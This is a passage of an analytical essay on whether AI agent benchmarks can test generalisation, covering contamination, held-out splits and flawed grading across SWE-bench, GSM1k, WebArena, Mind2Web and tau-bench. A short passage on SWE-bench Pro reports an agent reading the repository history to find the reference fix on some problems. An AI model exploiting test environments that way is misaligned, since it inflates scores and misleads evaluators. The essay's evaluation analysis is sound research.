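The scales can diverge widely, as two hypothetical agents show. Suppose human cognitive work divides into 40 equally common domains. Agent A's developer prepared it for every common task in 12 of them, including travel booking, bookkeeping, programming and legal research. It solves 90% of new requests in those 12 domains, however customers word them, and none in the other 28. Agent B's developer prepared it for only two domains, but it solves 55% of requests in all 40.

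| Scale | What it grades | Agent A's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Distance from familiar situations | Local generalisation |
| Morris and colleagues | Range of tasks at a set standard | Narrow |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Number and variety of domains mastered | G.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Kinds of change the agent can handle | New instructions, but not new domains |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Breadth of the claim a test can support | None, because the levels classify tests |

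The "Narrow" rating is debatable. Twelve domains are a wide range of tasks, but A cannot learn a new skill and can only do a clearly scoped set of tasks. If its developer spent another year preparing it for nine more domains, A would cover 21 of the 40 and rise to G.4. Its rating on Chollet's scale would stay the same, because it would be no better at unfamiliar tasks.

Whether A is more general than B depends on the standard for mastering a domain. If mastery means solving 80% of requests, A has mastered 12 domains and B none. At 50%, A has still mastered 12, but B has mastered all 40. Morris and colleagues make the standard explicit by giving performance its own axis, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave it to whoever applies their levels.

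A company whose work falls entirely within A's 12 domains should choose A. This is consistent with Chollet's view that task performance is the right measure when the specified task is the whole goal. A company that can't list its future jobs is better off with B, because for a request from a randomly chosen domain, A's chance of success is 12 × 90% / 40 = 27%, compared with 55% for B.

### Ratings of agents and ratings of tests

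Morris and colleagues rate agents, as do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whereas Kapoor and colleagues rate tests, and one agent can take tests at all four of their levels. Chollet's degrees describe a system, but assigning one requires knowing what the system and its developer had already encountered, so the degrees also constrain the test. The dimensions that Zhang and colleagues propose can describe either how a test differs from training or, after testing, which changes an agent can handle.

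Treating a test's breadth as the agent's breadth hides whether the agent can handle new domains. On a benchmark drawn from agent A's 12 domains, A scores 90% and agent B scores 55%. An advertiser might call A a general-purpose agent because the benchmark spans many domains. On a benchmark of domains that neither developer had prepared for, A would score 0% and B would still score 55%.

The opposite mistake is to design a test from an agent's rating. A designer who wants to check a claim of G.3 will naturally collect problems from several domains, but the definition of G.3 doesn't require any of those domains to be new to the agent. Agent A would pass such a test on preparation alone.

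The two kinds of rating also change for different reasons. An agent's coverage changes when someone retrains the model or rewrites the scaffold, while a test can lose its level even if its contents stay the same. If the test's designers publish the problems from a held-out thirteenth domain and A's developer successfully tunes on them, A gains a domain, but the benchmark no longer tests A on an unseen domain.

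## Benchmarks for a single task: new samples and changed conditions

Publishing a benchmark's problems quickly spoils it, and reusing them many times can spoil it too. The effect is easiest to see at the distribution-specific level, where the task and conditions stay fixed and the designer only has to supply requests the developer has not seen.

New samples usually come from a random split. An airline with a log of 1,000 booking requests might shuffle them, give 800 to the developer and hold back the other 200 for testing, so that the two groups differ only by chance. If the finished agent handles 180 of the 200 correctly, its score is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2 percentage points. Its success rate on further requests from the same source is therefore probably between 86% and 94%.

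A random split works less well if many of the problems resemble each other. Many of WebArena's problems share a template, so a random split would put versions of the same template on both sides. To test how an agent copes with new kinds of request, a designer has to keep all the problems from a template on the same side. SWE-bench has similar clusters. Simon Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists 850 of its 2,294 problems under a single project, the web framework Django. After a random split, an agent that had practised on old Django faults would face new Django faults, which is a fair test only for someone who maintains Django.

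### How a test set wears out

A developer who runs many scaffolds on one test and reports the best score will overstate that scaffold's success rate. The top score on a public benchmark is inflated in the same way, because it is the best from the whole field's agents. Suppose 1,000 agents, each with a long-run success rate of 80% on programming problems, take a test of 500 problems. If they fail independently, their scores will have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the best score will average about 86%. Real agents tend to fail on the same problems, which would make the best score less inflated but still too high.

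To find out how much of a score comes from selection, someone has to write a new test of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. GSM8K tests language models rather than agents, but it fits the distribution-specific level well because the task is narrow and arithmetic doesn't change.

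To build GSM1k, researchers at the data company Scale AI showed human writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked for new ones that took the same number of steps. The writers could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and they worked without language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final audit. The researchers dropped another 170 to make the sizes of the answers match those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

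A fall in scores would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the researchers ran three checks. In the first, they showed people four old problems and one new one and paid them to spot the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In the second, 14 people had 15 minutes on each set and solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, which suggests the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. In the third, two language models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

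Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whatever its size. The leading models of 2024, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic.

Leaked test problems explain only part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had seen it in training, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, assigned the text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models barely overfitted even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected training data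 that resembled the benchmark, or had chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score, either of which can cause overfitting even if no test problems leak.

The leading models' good results could mean that their developers were careful to avoid contamination, or that a strong enough model learns to do arithmetic even if it has also seen the answers. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company seems unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

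A replacement test's questions can start to leak as soon as people use it. Scale kept GSM1k private at first, but testing commercial models meant sending them the questions, so it also held back a few finished problems in case the rest leaked. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues instead proposed writing each problem as a small program that fills in new numbers for every test. No question then appears twice, but the questions are still variations on a fixed set of problems.

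### Choosing which conditions to change

A task-specific benchmark also needs to test the agent under new conditions. A random split can't provide these because the training and test samples come from the same pool, so the designer has to decide which changes are likely. For example, an agent that repairs software will encounter unfamiliar projects, other programming languages and code written after its model finished training.

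WebShop tested its agent on Amazon as well as in a simulated shop, which Kapoor and colleagues call a test of *sim2real* (simulation-to-reality) transfer. Designers don't have to guess which of the simulation's simplifications matter, because moving to the real site removes all of them at once. For the same reason, when an agent fails there, it's hard to tell why. Live tests are also hard to repeat, since products and prices change from day to day. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests aren't always practical.

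Designers have tried more kinds of shift on software repair than on any other task, mainly in benchmarks derived from SWE-bench. Each problem starts from an issue that people reported and fixed on GitHub. The agent gets the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests that will grade its work. Its change must pass tests that failed on the old code without breaking tests that already passed.

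| Benchmark | Problems | Source | Main change of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 | 12 Python projects | None |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 500 | The same 12 projects | None, but with clearer problems |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 42 projects | Nine languages other than Python |
| SWE-rebench | 860 by June 2026 | Recent Python issues | Later dates |
| SWE-bench Pro (2025) | 1,865 | 41 projects | New projects, larger repairs, some private code |

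OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair problems from SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. This made the scores more trustworthy but did not broaden the test.

The multilingual version covers C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust (*Intern-S2-Preview*, 2026). It tests an agent tuned only on Python under changed conditions. But its problems are public, so a developer can tune an agent on them, after which the languages are no longer new to it.

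Newer issues give some protection against this. According to *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), the original SWE-bench was hard to extend because it needed so much manual work. Other groups therefore used agents to collect issues and set up the software needed to run them, and one result was SWE-rebench. *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a collection that grows every month with issues from after the models' training cutoffs. The collection has to keep growing because an issue from February 2026 is new to a model trained on data up to 2025 but may not be new to its successor.

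AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came first in the February 2026 round with 65.3% on 57 fresh problems, and that the sixth-placed model scored 60.9%. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports a spread of nearly six points on the fresh problems, compared with 1.3 points among the top six models on SWE-bench Verified, which all scored around 80%. It treats the difference as a clue to how some models got their older scores. But 57 problems are weak evidence for this, because the standard error of a 65% score on that many problems is about 6 points, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all of them faced the same problems. The fall from about 80% to 65% also doesn't isolate the effect of using newer problems, because the new issues came from 46 projects and nobody had matched their difficulty to that of the old ones in the way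 Scale did for GSM1k.

### SWE-bench Pro and its private parts

Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to change several conditions at once. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts with no projects in common. The public set has 731 problems from 11 open-source projects. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists the languages in this set as Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The held-out set has 858 problems from 12 open-source projects, and the commercial set has 276 problems from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from start-ups. Scale publishes scores but not code for the commercial set, and neither for the held-out set.

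The repairs in SWE-bench Pro are also larger. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, and none is under ten lines, while 161 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. No project supplies more than about 100 of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, so an agent can't do well by being good at only one project, as it could with Django in the original.

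To make contamination less likely, Deng and colleagues took the open-source problems only from projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expect these legal terms to discourage companies from training on the code. The licences don't technically prevent training, and only the commercial set keeps its code off the public internet.

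### OpenAI's two reversals

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. Its engineers had re-examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests accept only one way of writing a correct solution. One requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. Other tests check for features that the description doesn't mention.

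OpenAI's other reason was leakage. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce original fixes or details of problem descriptions for some problems. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it. Leaked problems like these were no longer even new samples.

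Together, the two faults make very high scores hard to trust. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. R&D World (2026) lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 500 problems, that score allows at most 25 failures, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have guessed some hidden requirements from conventions in the surrounding code, but it could also have remembered the published fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though the research group still runs it.

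OpenAI advised other developers to report the public set of SWE-bench Pro instead. Its checks had found some leakage there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An audit led by AI agents had judged 200 of the 731 public problems broken, and human engineers had put the number at 249. Some faults were the same as before, but others made problems too easy because the tests let incomplete fixes pass. By then the best reported score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The software company Morph reports that in September 2026 Scale released a checked version with 642 public problems.

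### Public and private scores

Quoting a current SWE-bench Pro score requires saying who ran the test, because developers who use their own scaffolds report much higher figures than those on Scale's public leaderboard. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads that leaderboard with 61.5% (Scale Labs, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The highest figure reported by a developer is 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Morph takes from a collection of such reports. Some of the newest models have no SWE-bench Pro score. The November 2026 results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* omit both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but include 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, two newer coding benchmarks.

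The public and commercial sets allow a comparison like the one between GSM8K and GSM1k. The first two rows below come from Scale's launch tests in 2025. The others come from its 2026 leaderboards, and their commercial scores are as Morph reports them.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
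| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

Every model does worse on private code, and the order changes, with GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the public set and behind it on the commercial set. However, the commercial set is small, so the size of each model's drop is uncertain. The margins of error that Scale gives for the two sets combine to plus or minus 7 points for each model. GPT-5.4's drop of 15.7 points is therefore too large to be chance, while Claude Opus 4.6's true drop could be zero, since the measured drop is only 4.8 points.

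Some of the larger reported gaps compare scores from different test conditions. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set in the launch comparison and 41.8% on the current public leaderboard, where most models get up to 250 turns instead of 50. Subtracting the old commercial score from the newer public one gives a gap of 27 points, but most of that probably comes from the extra turns.

Even a fair comparison can't show why models do better on the public set. They may have seen its code, or developers may have tuned them on its problems. The start-ups' code may also be harder to work with, which is how Deng and colleagues explain the gap. For GSM1k, Scale could rule out a difference in difficulty by timing people for 15 minutes, but these problems can take a professional hours or days. Results on the unpublished held-out set would help, because Scale built it to resemble the public set. If models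 did equally well on the public and held-out sets but worse on the commercial one, overfitting to the public problems would be an unlikely explanation.

The test environment can also contain the answers. SWE-bench Pro's environments included each project's full history, including the later fix, as was reported to the developers of mini-swe-agent, the scaffold used for the 2026 scores in the table. Morph says that in a trial with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent used this history on 21 of 100 problems. The developers closed the loophole in March 2026, but Scale has not said which version it used for its scores. Epoch AI deletes the later history before it tests a model on SWE-bench Verified.

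### Small failures over many steps

An agent can be reliable at each step and still often fail the whole job. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of completing *k* steps is *p*ᵏ. An agent that fails 1% of steps would complete a 40-step job with probability 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, so it would fail about a third of such jobs. To complete 90% of them, it would need a failure rate of about 0.26% per step.

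A small change in conditions can therefore greatly reduce an agent's success rate. If a website redesign raises the failure rate per step from 0.1% to 1%, success on 40-step jobs falls from 96% to 67%. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes has an effective failure rate of 0.5% per step and completes 82% of the jobs.

The formula also holds only if the steps fail independently, and whether they do depends on what goes wrong. Kapoor and colleagues raise the problem of compounding for STeP, the web agent with hard-coded procedures, which may have to call different procedures dozens of times in one job. If a site update has an independent 1% chance of breaking each of 40 procedures, there is a 67% chance that all 40 keep working. If the job instead calls one procedure 40 times, the chance is 99%, because the update breaks either every call or none. An agent that relies on many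 separate assumptions about a site is therefore more exposed to drift than one that relies on a few.

### Why drift is hard to put into a test

WebArena can't show whether an agent would fail when a website changes, because its copies of websites stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues want designers to find changes that real sites have made and add them to the held-out set, though they acknowledge that this is difficult. Past redesigns may be a poor guide to future ones. Each altered site also needs checking, because a broken grading program and an agent failure look the same in the scores.

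Software projects make this easier because they record their changes publicly. A fix on GitHub often comes with tests that show whether it works, so SWE-rebench can turn recent fixes into new problems. When an airline redesigns its booking page, it doesn't publish a test of whether an agent has booked the right flight, so the benchmark's designers have to write one.

The altered sites must also stay secret. If designers publish a version in which the "Book" button has moved, a developer can add a rule for the new position, and the benchmark then tests two known layouts instead of one. Even if the sites are secret, developers who can submit agents repeatedly will eventually learn from the scores which rules still work. Designers can limit submissions and keep several redesigns in reserve, as Scale did with its spare maths problems. They can then replace the redesign in use before developers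 have had too many attempts at it.

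## Domain-general benchmarks and unseen tasks

A domain-general benchmark has to hold out whole tasks, along with every sample that belongs to them, because anyone can list the tasks in a published benchmark and write a procedure for each one. Keeping a website's next redesign secret protects a test of one task, but it doesn't stop a developer from preparing for the task itself.

### Splitting by group

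The designer first has to decide which samples belong together. In WebArena, samples made from the same template are an obvious group. In one template that Zhou and colleagues describe, the task is to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and each sample names a different pair of sites. Each template produced three or four samples on average.

If the designer holds back a random share *h* of the samples, a test sample whose template has *m* versions has about a 1 − *h*ᵐ⁻¹ probability of having at least one sibling in the development set. With a fifth of the samples held back and four versions per template, that probability is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so almost every test sample would resemble something the developer had already worked on.

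Splitting by group means randomly assigning whole templates, rather than individual samples, to the training or test set. If the designer drew 48 of WebArena's 241 templates for the test, it would contain about 160 samples, and no samples from those templates would remain in the training set. By contrast, *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) tests on 88 WebArena samples, chosen to keep the same distribution of intents as the full set, and uses the other 724 as training data for a memory that agents share. This is a sensible way to test whether records of similar jobs help, but it can't show how the agents would do on unfamiliar ones.

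Grouping samples by template is imperfect. Zhou and colleagues point out that two samples from one template can require quite different actions, such as creating an account on GitLab and creating one in an online shop. Different templates can also share a solution. STeP's developers used a single hard-coded procedure for searching a customer's orders to cover six WebArena templates, which have 30 samples in total. A split by template could put three of the six on each side, and the procedure would work on both. Splitting by website would prevent this, but WebArena has only six sites, so the result would depend heavily on which ones the designer held back.

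Samples in tool-use benchmarks are naturally grouped by tool. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that TaskBench, which tests agents on tasks that chain several tools, should hold out problems built from unfamiliar sets of tools. One request may need several tools, so the groups overlap. A designer can handle this by choosing which tools to hold out and putting every sample that needs any of them in the test set. If the held-out tool cancels bookings, a request to cancel one flight and book another goes in the test set, even though the developer has seen many booking requests.

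LLF-Bench, a set of interactive learning problems, paraphrases its instructions to discourage developers from overfitting their prompts. This exposes agents that depend on exact phrases, but the eight kinds of problem stay the same, so paraphrasing alone doesn't test whether an agent can handle a new kind.

### WebArena and STeP

Zhou and colleagues chose WebArena's sites from the most common categories in about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They built copies of a shop, a Reddit-style forum, GitLab and a content management system, and added a map, Wikipedia, a calculator and a scratchpad. Their best agent, which used GPT-4, solved 14.41% of the 812 samples. The human success rate was 78.24%. They published all the samples, so WebArena has no held-out set.

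By mid-2024 SteP (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023) led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. The agent has a library of 14 "policies", each a prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of subproblem. A policy can act on the page, call another policy, or finish and return its result to the policy that called it. For instance, to find every change a user made across several software projects, one search policy goes through the projects and calls a second search policy for each.

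Sodhi and colleagues wrote the policies by grouping WebArena requests that need the same procedure. One policy supplies the suffix "/user/user_name" for reaching a user's profile on the forum, and another supplies one for sorting products by price. Other instructions are closer to the samples. When looking for reviews, the model should search only for the first word of a product's name, "like Zoe, or Antonia or Chloe". If a customer wants to change the delivery address on an order, the model should reply that this isn't possible.

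In the paper's own test with GPT-4 Turbo, STeP solved 33.5% of samples, compared with 14.9% for earlier GPT-4 agents that used a single prompt. The 14 policies covered at least 50 of the 170 kinds of request the paper counts. The gains were largest on the forum, where success rose from 11% to 59%. Sodhi and colleagues say the policies cover a larger share of the requests there and in the shop, which suggests that much of the gain came from instructions written for those requests. But when they put the instructions into one prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, it solved only 23% of samples. Dividing the instructions among policies therefore also helped, and this part of the design doesn't depend on WebArena's sites.

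Kapoor and colleagues accept that these choices made sense for an agent meant to handle tasks known in advance. A company that wants to automate 50 routine jobs on its own order system would be wise to make the same choices. Sodhi and colleagues list manually written policies as a limitation, because each new domain needs someone who knows it well enough to find the recurring subtasks and write a prompt for each.

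STeP's score shows that a 2024 model with site-specific help could do about a third of these jobs on these sites, but a buyer can't infer from it how STeP would do on an unfamiliar site. Kapoor and colleagues expect its accuracy there to be drastically lower, because none of the hard-coded policies would work. They are probably right, but STeP can also click, type and scroll like any other web agent, so on sites of similar difficulty it might still complete about 15% of the jobs, as earlier agents did without such help.

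There is some evidence that STeP can handle new tasks. On MiniWoB++, a collection of simple web exercises, Sodhi and colleagues wrote demonstrations for only six tasks, and STeP averaged 96% across 45 by combining the procedures it had. But these pages are far simpler than WebArena's, and all 45 tasks were public when the developers chose their six.

The 35.8% figure is unreliable even as a measure of known tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that the evaluation left out eight samples for unclear reasons and marked some failures as successes. The copy of Reddit also limits how often a user can post, which affected 30 of the 129 Reddit samples. In one logged run, the site refused a post, the agent correctly reported that it couldn't continue, and the grading program gave it full marks.

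Kapoor and colleagues would test general web use by adding new websites and tasks, such as booking a train or a flight. *WebChoreArena* (2025) instead keeps WebArena's sites, except the map, and adds 117 new task templates. An agent tuned on WebArena would therefore face new tasks on familiar sites. For example, the address STeP uses for user profiles should still work, even where its other procedures don't. The new tasks are also harder by design and require more memory and arithmetic, so a lower score could come from either their unfamiliarity or their difficulty.

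### Mind2Web's three test sets

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has three held-out test sets that differ in how far they are from the training data. The benchmark contains 2,350 samples from 137 real websites in five broad areas (travel, shopping, entertainment, service and information). The "cross-domain" set contains all the samples from service and information. The "cross-website" set contains samples from sites in the other three areas that the model never sees in training. The "cross-task" set is a random fifth of the samples left after that, and the remaining 1,009 are for training.

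The benchmark uses saved copies of web pages, and at each step the model must choose the right element on the page and the right operation, such as clicking or typing. These are the shares of steps that three models got right:

| Test set | Samples | What is new | Flan-T5-XL | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 252 | Requests | 52.0% | 17.4% | 36.2% |
| Cross-website | 177 | Websites | 38.9% | 16.2% | 30.1% |
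| Cross-domain | 912 | Websites and area of activity | 39.6% | 18.6% | 26.4% |

Flan-T5-XL, a fairly small open model, was trained on the 1,009 samples. The two GPT models had only three worked examples in their prompts. Deng, Gu and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 50 samples from each set because of the cost.

The trained model, Flan-T5-XL, loses 13 points when the websites are new, but it loses no more when the area of activity is new too. GPT-3.5 provides a rough check on whether the unfamiliar sites are simply harder, because it had not trained on any of the three sets. It did about equally well on all of them, and *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports the same pattern for a web agent trained on other data. The sets therefore seem to be about equally hard, and most of Flan-T5-XL's loss probably comes from the change of website. GPT-4's scores do fall from one set to the next, but 50 samples are too few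 to support a firm conclusion.

Deng, Gu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is the variety of website designs. Tasks in different areas share many operations, such as filling in a form or filtering a list, and a language model may already know roughly how to break these tasks into steps. It has more trouble finding the right button on a page it hasn't seen. If so, holding out websites is almost as demanding for such models as holding out whole areas. But Mind2Web has no set that pairs new areas with familiar sites, so it can't separate the difficulty of a new task from that of a new website.

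The step scores also overstate the models' ability, because each step starts from the correct history even if the model got the previous step wrong. When every step had to be right, Flan-T5-XL completed 5.2% of the cross-task samples, 5.1% of the cross-website samples and 2.9% of the cross-domain samples. Some of these failures are due to harsh grading. *ScribeAgent* found that the benchmark marks some choices wrong even though they do the same thing as the expected one, such as clicking a different "next page" button.

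The name "cross-task" is misleading because the set is a random fifth of the samples from familiar websites, so it will mostly contain familiar kinds of request. Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024) found in *AdaptAgent* that this set overlaps with the training set, and they amended it before using it. In the terms used here, the cross-task set holds out samples rather than tasks, and only the cross-domain set comes close to the test a domain-general claim needs.

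Verma and colleagues also gave agents one or two human demonstrations from each new website or area, which raised the share of completed tasks by 3.4 to 7.2 percentage points on Mind2Web and VisualWebArena, a related benchmark. Because the starting scores were low, this was a relative gain of 21% to 66%. Including even a couple of samples from a held-out site in the development set could therefore noticeably inflate the result.

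Researchers still use the three sets, for example in *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026), where agents build up a memory of past jobs. The sets remain useful when a researcher controls everything the agent learns from, but they are weaker evidence about a commercial agent, because Mind2Web has been public since 2023 and the agent's developer could have trained on all five areas.

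### New rooms, same chores

In ALFWorld, an agent does household chores in a simulated home, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. *ALFWorld* (2020) describes 120 rooms, divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms, and two test sets. The "seen" set uses rooms from training, with the objects in different places. The "unseen" set uses new rooms with different layouts and furniture, and the paper describes it as a test of out-of-distribution generalisation.

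The "unseen" set does test whether an agent can handle new rooms, since an agent that has memorised where the mugs are in one kitchen will fail in another. But both test sets contain the same six types of chore as the training data, so a developer could write six procedures, leave the agent to find the objects, and do well on the "unseen" set. The set is similar to Mind2Web's cross-website set, with new rooms instead of new websites.

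Kapoor and colleagues recommend training on some of the six task types and testing on the others. For instance, if the developer left all washing chores out of training, the agent would have to work out that a dirty apple should go to the sink before the fridge. Such a test could use the existing rooms and objects, since only the split between training and test tasks has to change.

### Live websites and whole computers

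Mind2Web uses saved web pages, which can't respond to an action nobody recorded, so an agent that takes a different but valid route fails. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction with Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Agents did much worse on it than their developers had reported on WebVoyager, an earlier web benchmark. Many of the newer agents failed to beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The exceptions were OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7.

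Online-Mind2Web includes some drift because its live websites change over time. However, its list of 300 tasks is fixed, and a developer can practise each one on the same sites that the test uses. Designers of live benchmarks could avoid this fairly easily. They cannot hide the websites, but they could publish half of the tasks and keep the rest private, placing similar tasks in the same half.

On the leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues published in October 2025, the best result on Online-Mind2Web was 42.3%, from SeeAct with GPT-5, at a cost of $171. Browser-Use, another web scaffold, came second with Claude Sonnet 4, scoring 40.0% at a cost of $1,577. With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so chance could easily explain the difference in accuracy, but not the difference in cost. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are not a reliable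 guide to the current limit of web agents.

OSWorld widens the domain from the browser to the whole computer. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the benchmark provides Ubuntu, Windows and macOS environments with everyday programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the email program Thunderbird. An agent might have to edit a document or manage a mailbox. The benchmark is broad because it covers many programs, but if a developer has practised with all of them, the agent can score highly without being able to learn a new one.

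The obvious choice here is to hold out whole applications. A researcher could tune an agent on browser and office jobs and reserve every job involving GIMP for the test, including those that begin in another program. A second split by operating system would test a narrower kind of generalization, because editing the same document on Windows instead of Ubuntu is the same task under changed conditions.

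### Customer service, one business at a time

τ-bench and its successors broaden customer service by adding types of business. At the telecoms company in τ²-Bench, customers ask for help with their accounts, their service plans and technical faults. According to *TabAgent* (2026), the telecoms part also differs in that the agent and the simulated customer both act on a shared environment, whereas in the airline and the shop only the agent has tools. *MAD-OPD* (2026) adds that τ²-Bench can generate tasks by combining smaller components, and that its latest release includes voice conversations and a banking domain.

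The bank's policy, unlike the airline's, is not in the agent's instructions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the leading models solve around 25% of the 97 banking tasks on a single attempt. Even when researchers put the documents needed for each task into the prompt, the best models reach only about 40%. Finding the right rule is therefore part of the difficulty, but the models also often fail to apply rules they have been given.

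The tasks for all these businesses are public, and no business is reserved for testing. A researcher can still create a held-out test by tuning an agent on the airline and the shop, then testing it on telecoms. This would test general customer service much better than testing on new airline customers, because the requests, tools and rules would all be new. The agent would also have to guide customers who can take actions themselves, so a low score would not be enough to tell which of these changes caused it.

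One benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), now has a private test. In this benchmark, a coding agent builds a customer-service agent instead of acting as one. The coding agent receives a company's handbooks, chat transcripts and spreadsheets, can question a simulated client in some tasks, and must keep the finished agent within a budget. Simulated customers then test the finished agent in conversations the coding agent has never seen. There are 53 public tasks across the airline, the shop, the telecoms company and the bank, and another 53 that the designers intend to keep private.

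Shi and colleagues also rewrote the airline and shop domains. They changed the brand names and replaced every value in the policies, such as fees and limits, then updated the databases and expected outcomes to match. A model that has memorised the published airline policy will build an agent that follows the wrong rules. The researchers did not change the telecoms and banking domains because they found far less evidence that models had memorised them.

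The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, built agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, while reference agents written by experts passed 82.2%. Banking supplies 35 of the 53 public tasks, so two-thirds of this average comes from one type of business. The private set can show whether a developer has tuned a coding agent to the public tasks. But if it covers the same four businesses, it can't show how well the coding agent would build agents for a different business.

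## General-purpose benchmarks and unseen domains

A customer-service agent tested in a new kind of business is still doing customer service, so the test doesn't show whether it can work in other fields. Testing the claim that one agent can work in any field requires a field its developers did not prepare it for. Such a test is much harder to arrange than one with a new task or website.

### What holding out a domain requires

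A designer might want to know whether an agent built for web use, programming and customer service could also schedule the equipment in a research laboratory. To find out, they would have to simulate a laboratory, give the agent tools to act on it, write a varied set of tasks and program the grading for each one. Connecting the agent to all this without special adaptation is a separate problem.

The designer of a general-purpose benchmark has to keep the name of the held-out domain secret as well as its problems. Developers may know that a task-specific test is about booking flights, because its score is only meant to show how well an agent books flights. But knowing the name of a held-out domain can spoil the test. Someone who hears that the next domain is laboratory scheduling can write scheduling procedures or buy training data from laboratories without seeing a single problem. Outsiders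 can't do much with a score from an unnamed domain, however, because they don't know whether it resembles their own work. The designer can name the domain after the test, but then has to build another for the next round of agents.

On a narrow reading of Chollet's developer-aware sense, a domain is new if developers have neither trained the agent on jobs from it nor tuned a scaffold for it. For commercial models, usually only the developer knows whether that is true.

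Researchers who do their own tuning can get held-out tests from existing benchmarks. With four benchmarks, each covering a different domain, they can tune a scaffold on three domains, test it on the fourth, and repeat this with each domain left out in turn. This gives four fair tests of the scaffold, but the model inside it may have been trained on all four domains.

### One benchmark or a collection

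Kapoor and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a collection of domain-general benchmarks might work better than a single general-purpose one.

The designer of a dedicated benchmark can require every agent to attempt every task under the same rules, and can set some domains aside before publishing the rest. The designer can also include tasks that cross domains. For example, an agent might have to read a customer's complaint, find and fix the fault in the company's program, and reply to the customer. A collection of separate tests would only test these steps individually.

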